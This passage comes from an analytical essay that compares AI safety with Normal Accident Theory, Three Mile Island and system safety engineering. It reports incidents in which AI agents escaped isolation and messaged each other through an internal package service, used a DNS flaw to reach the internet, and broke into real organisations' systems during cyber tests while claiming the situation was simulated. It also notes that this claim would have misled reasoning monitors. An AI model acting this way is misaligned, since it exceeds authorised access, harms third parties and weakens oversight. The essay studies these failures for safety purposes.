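The best way to reconcile the two views is probably to treat culture and coupling as affecting safety in different ways. Complexity makes surprises inevitable. A good culture reduces careless mistakes and helps people notice surprises sooner, while loose coupling gives them time to respond. Together they can make catastrophes rare, which may be enough if the damage from any one accident is limited, but not if a single failure could be irreversible, as Hendrycks and colleagues think some AI failures could be. They acknowledge that the practices of high-reliability organizations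 are "not a panacea" and say that AI developers will have to go beyond them.

### Layered safeguards at OpenAI

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and called for nuclear-style safeguards in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of the inevitable failures are growing (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He proposed that AI companies add redundant safeguards, because people will sometimes make mistakes and no single mistake should be able to cause a disaster (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, 2026).

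Three Mile Island shows that redundancy has limits. The plant had emergency pumps and a backup for the relief valve, but a single misunderstanding of what was wrong led the operators to cut back the pumps and leave the backup valve open. The containment building did much better, largely because it didn't depend on the operators' understanding.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the company's layers of protection. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes four of them: training models to behave as intended, limiting what they can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what they do. While a model is still in training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can trust the model to behave well yet. Once employees start using the model at work, it can access the internet and the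 company's source code, so isolation protects less and safety depends more on how the model behaves.

OpenAI strengthened these measures after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that agents meant to be isolated from each other left messages in an internal service for managing software packages. They also reached the internet through that service.

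This looks a lot like interactive complexity. A service with an ordinary job connected things that its designers meant to keep apart, much as the pump room did on Perrow's tanker. The Swiss cheese model's main weakness is that it works well only if the layers fail independently, and here the same service made a hole in two of them.

In September an agent in training got out another way, through a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

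OpenAI also has a central system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For its most advanced models, output stops if Control Room breaks down. This is a better design than the relief valve at Three Mile Island, which failed in the dangerous position. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in September most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the problem.

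Some of OpenAI's rules resemble the habits of high-reliability organizations. For example, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the company investigates failures that did no harm. But if people disagree about publication, an internal advisory group decides. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that it will be hard to make its safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its reason, that new complexity emerges as models become more capable, is close to Perrow's reason for doubting safety systems.

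### Self-regulation after the accident

Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), draws a different lesson from the nuclear industry, that companies can regulate themselves. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. Perrow's article helps explain why they needed it. The parts of a reactor are tightly coupled, but each plant is only loosely connected to the rest of the industry. Perrow writes that "loose coupling muffles warnings", and the operators in Pennsylvania had learned nothing from the valve failure in Ohio.

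Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI firms are hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and a serious accident could damage them all. He wants them to act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences, although he considers government regulation essential.

However, AI companies don't have quite the same incentives as the nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most electric utilities were regional monopolies, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, and Maas pointed out that the details of an incident may reveal how a company's system works. The nuclear industry's inspectors also had the backing of the NRC, which could order a plant to shut down.

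AI companies have nothing comparable behind their voluntary promises. OpenAI has pledged to develop standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced a voluntary accord in which companies promised internal controls and independent audits. Dan Steinbock objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. The objection is serious because the company most willing to take risks is also the most likely to ignore a voluntary rule.

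### Three Mile Island as a warning shot

People who think governments won't regulate AI until something goes wrong sometimes see Three Mile Island as an encouraging precedent, because it was a warning that killed nobody outright and still changed public opinion. Before the accident, about 60 percent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were each at roughly 45 percent.

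The size of the accident doesn't fully explain this reaction, since some earlier nuclear accidents had killed people and drawn far less attention. *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had come out less than two weeks before. In the first week, the accident took up 40 percent of the evening television news. Company spokespeople made things worse by giving reassurances they later had to withdraw. An AI accident of the same size might get much less attention if it happened in a busy week.

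Public concern also didn't guarantee good regulation. The government reorganized the NRC, but the agency still failed to inspect some plants and often lacked the technical knowledge to see what needed changing. The industry's self-regulation seems to have worked better, because the companies knew more about their reactors. If AI is harder to understand than a reactor, regulators who start preparing only after an accident may do even worse.

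One accident can't support a confident prediction about another technology. American politics is more partisan than it was in 1979, and the AI industry may have more influence than the nuclear industry had. A meltdown is also easier to picture than an AI system pursuing the wrong goal, although people in 1979 were afraid partly because the danger was invisible and poorly understood.

CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) treats the same history as a warning about backlash. By 1984, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power, and CNAS cites an analysis that associates the accident with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. CNAS worries that a large AI disaster could similarly destroy public trust and leave the United States behind its competitors. It therefore opposed plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute,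 but it also opposed heavy regulation based on speculative fears.

The 72 percent figure probably overstates the accident's influence. Economic trends and regulations from the 1960s and 1970s explain much of the US slowdown in building reactors. But CNAS is right that a warning shot can lead people to reject a technology without making it much safer. Whether that would be a bad outcome for AI depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Someone who shares Perrow's original view of nuclear power might welcome a 72 percent decline.

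日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI called its July 2026 incident a warning shot for itself and the world. In August the company announced that it had paused part of its latest model's training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

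## Objections to the comparison and the evidence on them

The arguments so far mostly assume that Perrow's reading of Three Mile Island is correct. If he was wrong, the comparison with AI loses its best example, because *Accidents, Normal* excludes most of the other famous disasters.

### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

Hopkins (2001) argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that the accident was not "normal" and that management failures readily explain it. He held that major accidents happen largely because organizations fail to pass on information. He also thought that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that blaming management does this equally well.

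Much in the record supports Hopkins. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water injection, as the crew at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. According to the President's Commission, Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the accident would have uncovered the core.

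In Perrow's account, an engineer named Kelley had investigated Davis-Besse and wanted the company to tell every plant with similar equipment not to cut the injection too soon. His superiors took up the request and sent it to the customer service division. A manager there named Karrasch said he had given it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Months later a colleague asked Karrasch about it at the water cooler, and he said something like "it's okay, no problem". The colleague couldn't tell which problem he meant and didn't ask further.

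Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, had separately worked out how a rising pressurizer level could mislead operators. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters. An NRC official raised a similar concern in January 1978, but the Commission found that the NRC didn't notify the utilities. Relief valves had also failed at least 11 times at other plants, and the one in Unit 2 had failed once before.

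Perrow calls Michelson's report "remarkably prescient", but argues that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Karrasch told the investigators that the memo had been a low priority compared with new NRC safety standards, and Perrow thinks he was right. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox also feared that leaving the injection on would make the system go solid. After the accident, the company sent out new instructions. These proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the next revision moved back towards the old instructions.

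The trouble with the new instructions is Perrow's best evidence, since it suggests that management had no simple, correct rule to pass on. But his point about hindsight applies better to the thousands of routine reports than to these memos. The memos described the misleading water level and the mistake it would cause, and their supporters spent months asking for an answer.

Some of the manufacturer's engineers had anticipated the Three Mile Island accident, whereas a system accident should surprise the designers. The operators had not anticipated it. Hopkins is therefore probably right that the industry could have prevented the accident, and Perrow is right that the crew could hardly have understood it at the time.

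The Commission concluded that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable" because of poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. People can fix all of these problems, so the conclusion gives Perrow less support than the phrase suggests.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to AI. It argues that it is a misconception to see disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards and did not act. For Three Mile Island, it cites fragmented knowledge of the state of maintenance, presumably meaning the closed feedwater valves. The disregarded memos would have been a stronger example.

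### Can anyone test the claim that accidents are inevitable?

No safety record can refute a theory that predicts only that an accident will happen sooner or later. Any event with a constant yearly risk, however small, will almost certainly happen eventually.

Calling the Three Mile Island accident "inevitable" may add little to what the Reactor Safety Study of 1974, known as WASH-1400, had already estimated. The study calculated the chances of many possible reactor accidents and found small leaks of the kind at Three Mile Island much more likely than the huge pipe breaks that designers had planned for. The Commission noted that American reactors had run for a combined total of more than 400 years by 1979, and that on the study's figures such an accident was to be expected by then.

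Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1 in 400 per reactor-year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 399/400, so the chance of at least one accident in 400 years is:

1 − (399/400)^400 ≈ 0.63

That chance is about 63 percent, and the calculation doesn't depend on complexity or tight coupling. It would be the same for a factory with an unreliable boiler. The 72 reactors then operating in the United States would have accumulated another 400 reactor-years in only five and a half years. If better training and instruments had reduced the risk to 1 in 4,000, the chance of an accident over that period would have been under 10 percent. Estimating the risk is therefore more useful than calling an accident inevitable.

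The answer also depends on what counts as an accident "like" Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 put the risk of a core melt at only about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 2 percent over 400 reactor-years. But the Commission presumably meant leaks of this size, whether or not the core melted.

Perrow made one numerical forecast. He wrote in 1981 that at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents had preceded Three Mile Island in the United States, and that about sixteen more would follow in the next five years, or 400 reactor-years. This forecast extends the past rate of roughly one every 25 reactor-years. If that rate had stayed constant, the five-year total would usually have fallen between 9 and 24 because of chance variation.

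Nobody can fairly judge whether this forecast was right, because Perrow didn't list the first sixteen or define a near accident. No later accident at an American commercial plant has been as serious as Three Mile Island, but that doesn't refute him, since he was counting near accidents too. Even a correct forecast wouldn't have shown that complexity was the cause, only that the rate had stayed the same.

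Perrow also wrote that serious accidents in high-risk systems were rare enough to allow "another five or ten years of grace". The Bhopal gas leak followed in 1984 and Chernobyl in 1986. *Accidents, Normal* counts neither as a normal accident, although their timing seems to support his prediction.

A better test would compare industries. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial aircraft have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which Perrow placed much lower on his grid, has always been dangerous. They also cite the high accident rates of chemical plants, but this example is less convincing because Perrow classed those plants as complex and tightly coupled too.

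Perrow could reply that his theory predicts system accidents, which are a small share of all accidents. But that reply requires deciding which accidents count as system accidents, and how complex each industry is, without first looking at its safety record. In a footnote quoted by Leveson and colleagues, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had system accidents. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" without testing the grid on new systems.

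Claims that AI accidents are inevitable have the same problem, because they are testable only if they specify the kind of accident, the systems and the period. Placements of AI on Perrow's grid have so far relied on judgment rather than measurement.

### How close did the accident come to killing people?

Some writers make Three Mile Island sound deadlier than the investigators did. Bianchi and colleagues say it came "perilously close to killing thousands", and Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Chernobyl with the phrase "its own Chernobyl". Even Leveson and colleagues, who criticize Perrow's theory, write that it nearly caused a disastrous release of radiation.

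The Commission examined how the accident could have gone differently by changing events in the sequence and working out the consequences. Some changes would have led to a better outcome than the real one. Several would have released more radioactive iodine, though not enough to endanger public health. Two or three would have led to more melting, with effects that were much harder to calculate.

The Commission concluded that the building and bedrock would probably have contained even a full meltdown. It based this on a further scenario, in which the fuel melts through the steel vessel and some of it reaches the building's floor. Water there would have covered the fuel, but the operators would have had to keep removing heat for many months.

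Much of the core had already melted, without a dangerous release, when Perrow in 1981 gave a melted core as an example of how the accident could have been worse. That outcome makes the Commission's conclusion about the building more believable, but it also shows how little anyone knew about the core when the Commission did its calculations.

Chernobyl's reactor had no containment building comparable to Three Mile Island's. A similar disaster in Pennsylvania would have required both a meltdown and a way for large amounts of radioactive material to escape the building, and the Commission found no likely escape route. It warned, however, that this finding depended on the plant's design and the bedrock under it, and that someone else might think of a worse scenario. Thousands of deaths were possible, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the accident came "perilously close" to causing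 them.

### Does the theory fit systems that pursue goals?

Normal Accident Theory might not apply to AI agents, because an agent that meets an obstacle may well look for a way around it, which the valves and pumps in a nuclear plant cannot do.

A good test case is a series of break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic analyzed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In tests built by an outside partner, each model had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Across four incidents and seven runs, models broke into real organizations' systems.

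The incidents fit Perrow's idea of interactive complexity fairly well. The open connection and the false instruction were each simple mistakes, but together they made the error hard for the model to detect, because a model that expects a simulation can interpret every sign that its environment is real as a sign that the simulation is realistic. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and in one incident the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real company. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested its models in an exercise that gave such mixed signals and couldn't be solved within the exercise's limits.

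The operators who explained away one odd reading after another also have a close parallel in Claude Mythos 5, a model that met plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic later showed this evidence one piece at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to be from real systems.

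But the incidents don't fit Perrow's other condition, tight coupling. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so a person watching them would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic found the first three incidents only by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, and that search missed the fourth, which had happened in January. On Perrow's grid, this puts the tests closer to universities, which he classed as complex but loosely coupled, than to nuclear reactors.

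Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' behavior. The September assessment described that behavior as misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about harm while trying to finish the task.

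The evidence for this verdict comes partly from rerunning the incident, which nobody can do with a reactor accident. Anthropic returned Mythos 5 to a chosen point, changed the evidence it saw and ran it again. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the situation was real just before the model committed to its most harmful plan, the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it still acted outside the test's limits in about 45 percent of reruns, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet always stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22 percent of reruns.

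The biggest difference from Three Mile Island is that better information mostly changed what Mythos 5 wrote, not what it did. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the cooling because they misunderstood what was happening, and they would presumably have left it on if they had known that the core was losing water. Perrow's theory helps explain how the model got the opportunity, but not why it kept going.

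Failures are also more likely to combine when a model is pursuing a goal. On Perrow's account, small failures combine by chance, but a model that spends hours trying one route after another relies much less on chance to find a gap. It can also weaken several safeguards at once. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claim that everything was simulated would have misled them too.

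Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Archer and Suhendra (2026) go further in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, arguing that recent incidents of this kind show the limits of AI's intelligence. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story from within and can't reassess whether the plan still makes sense.

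Another of Anthropic's experiments gives this view some support. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to access, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if the reminder came three turns earlier. But "can't" is too strong, because another model eventually realized that its surroundings were real and ended its attack. This may have been luck, since that model continued its attack in most reruns.

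Hopkins's objection applies here too. The severity of both problems surprised Anthropic, but the company had already reported milder forms of them in the documents it publishes about its models.

### System safety as an alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, takes Perrow's two properties, complexity and coupling, seriously but rejects his pessimism. She and her colleagues argue that both are largely design choices. A nuclear reaction may be hard to slow down, but different plants can control it in different ways. They think Perrow generalized from the United States, where regulators had historically mandated one basic reactor design. More loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so engineers have to decide how much performance to give up for safety.

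Their approach, system safety, treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, whether or not any part has broken. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed because its landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software interpreted the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

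Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backup devices add complexity and can encourage people to take risks. But they consider backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. It is usually better to remove the hazard, separate parts that don't need to interact, or use an interlock, which physically prevents a dangerous combination, such as the power being on in a high-voltage cabinet while its door is open.

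This partly answers Perrow's claim that nobody can anticipate every combination of failures. The cabinet's designer doesn't need to imagine every reason someone might open the door. Similarly, a test computer with no physical connection to the internet would have kept Claude offline, whatever mistakes people made in the instructions and whatever Claude inferred from them.

System safety can also account for components that make decisions. Leveson and colleagues say that every controller, human or automated, needs a model of the process it controls, and that accidents often happen when this model no longer matches reality. The operators at Three Mile Island thought the reactor vessel was full, and Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The remedy is to improve the controller's feedback and limit what it can do when its model is wrong.

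Several researchers have applied this approach to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends looking for hazards in the whole system. An assessment of crime-prediction software, for example, would include where the police data came from. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) tested a hazard analysis called STPA on AI systems and found that STPA's step for identifying unsafe control actions needed little modification. One such action was a developer choosing a bad threshold for a filter, which then let harmful images through.

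Kroll and colleagues draw the broadest conclusion. They argue that tests of a model's alignment or bias measure a component, and can't establish that the system around it is safe. They want critics to have real authority to challenge safety claims, investigators to have records that let them trace decisions, and leaders to commit in advance to acting on warnings. Their example is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree beforehand how much failure they will accept, and delay new features once a service exceeds the limit. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this works because reliability is in the company's long-term interest, and that regulation may have to put pressure on companies when safety isn't in their interest.

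The break-ins support much of this argument, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. But Kroll and colleagues go too far when they reject the question of risk "from AI", because the model's own behavior also matters. In a separate test that Anthropic describes, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorized actions. In a simulated version of the earlier incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

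System safety works best when engineers can define the dangerous state and build a barrier against it. For example, they can keep a test computer off the internet, but an agent whose job is to use the internet needs the connection. It has to follow a rule more like "act only on systems whose owners have agreed", which is much harder to enforce with an interlock.
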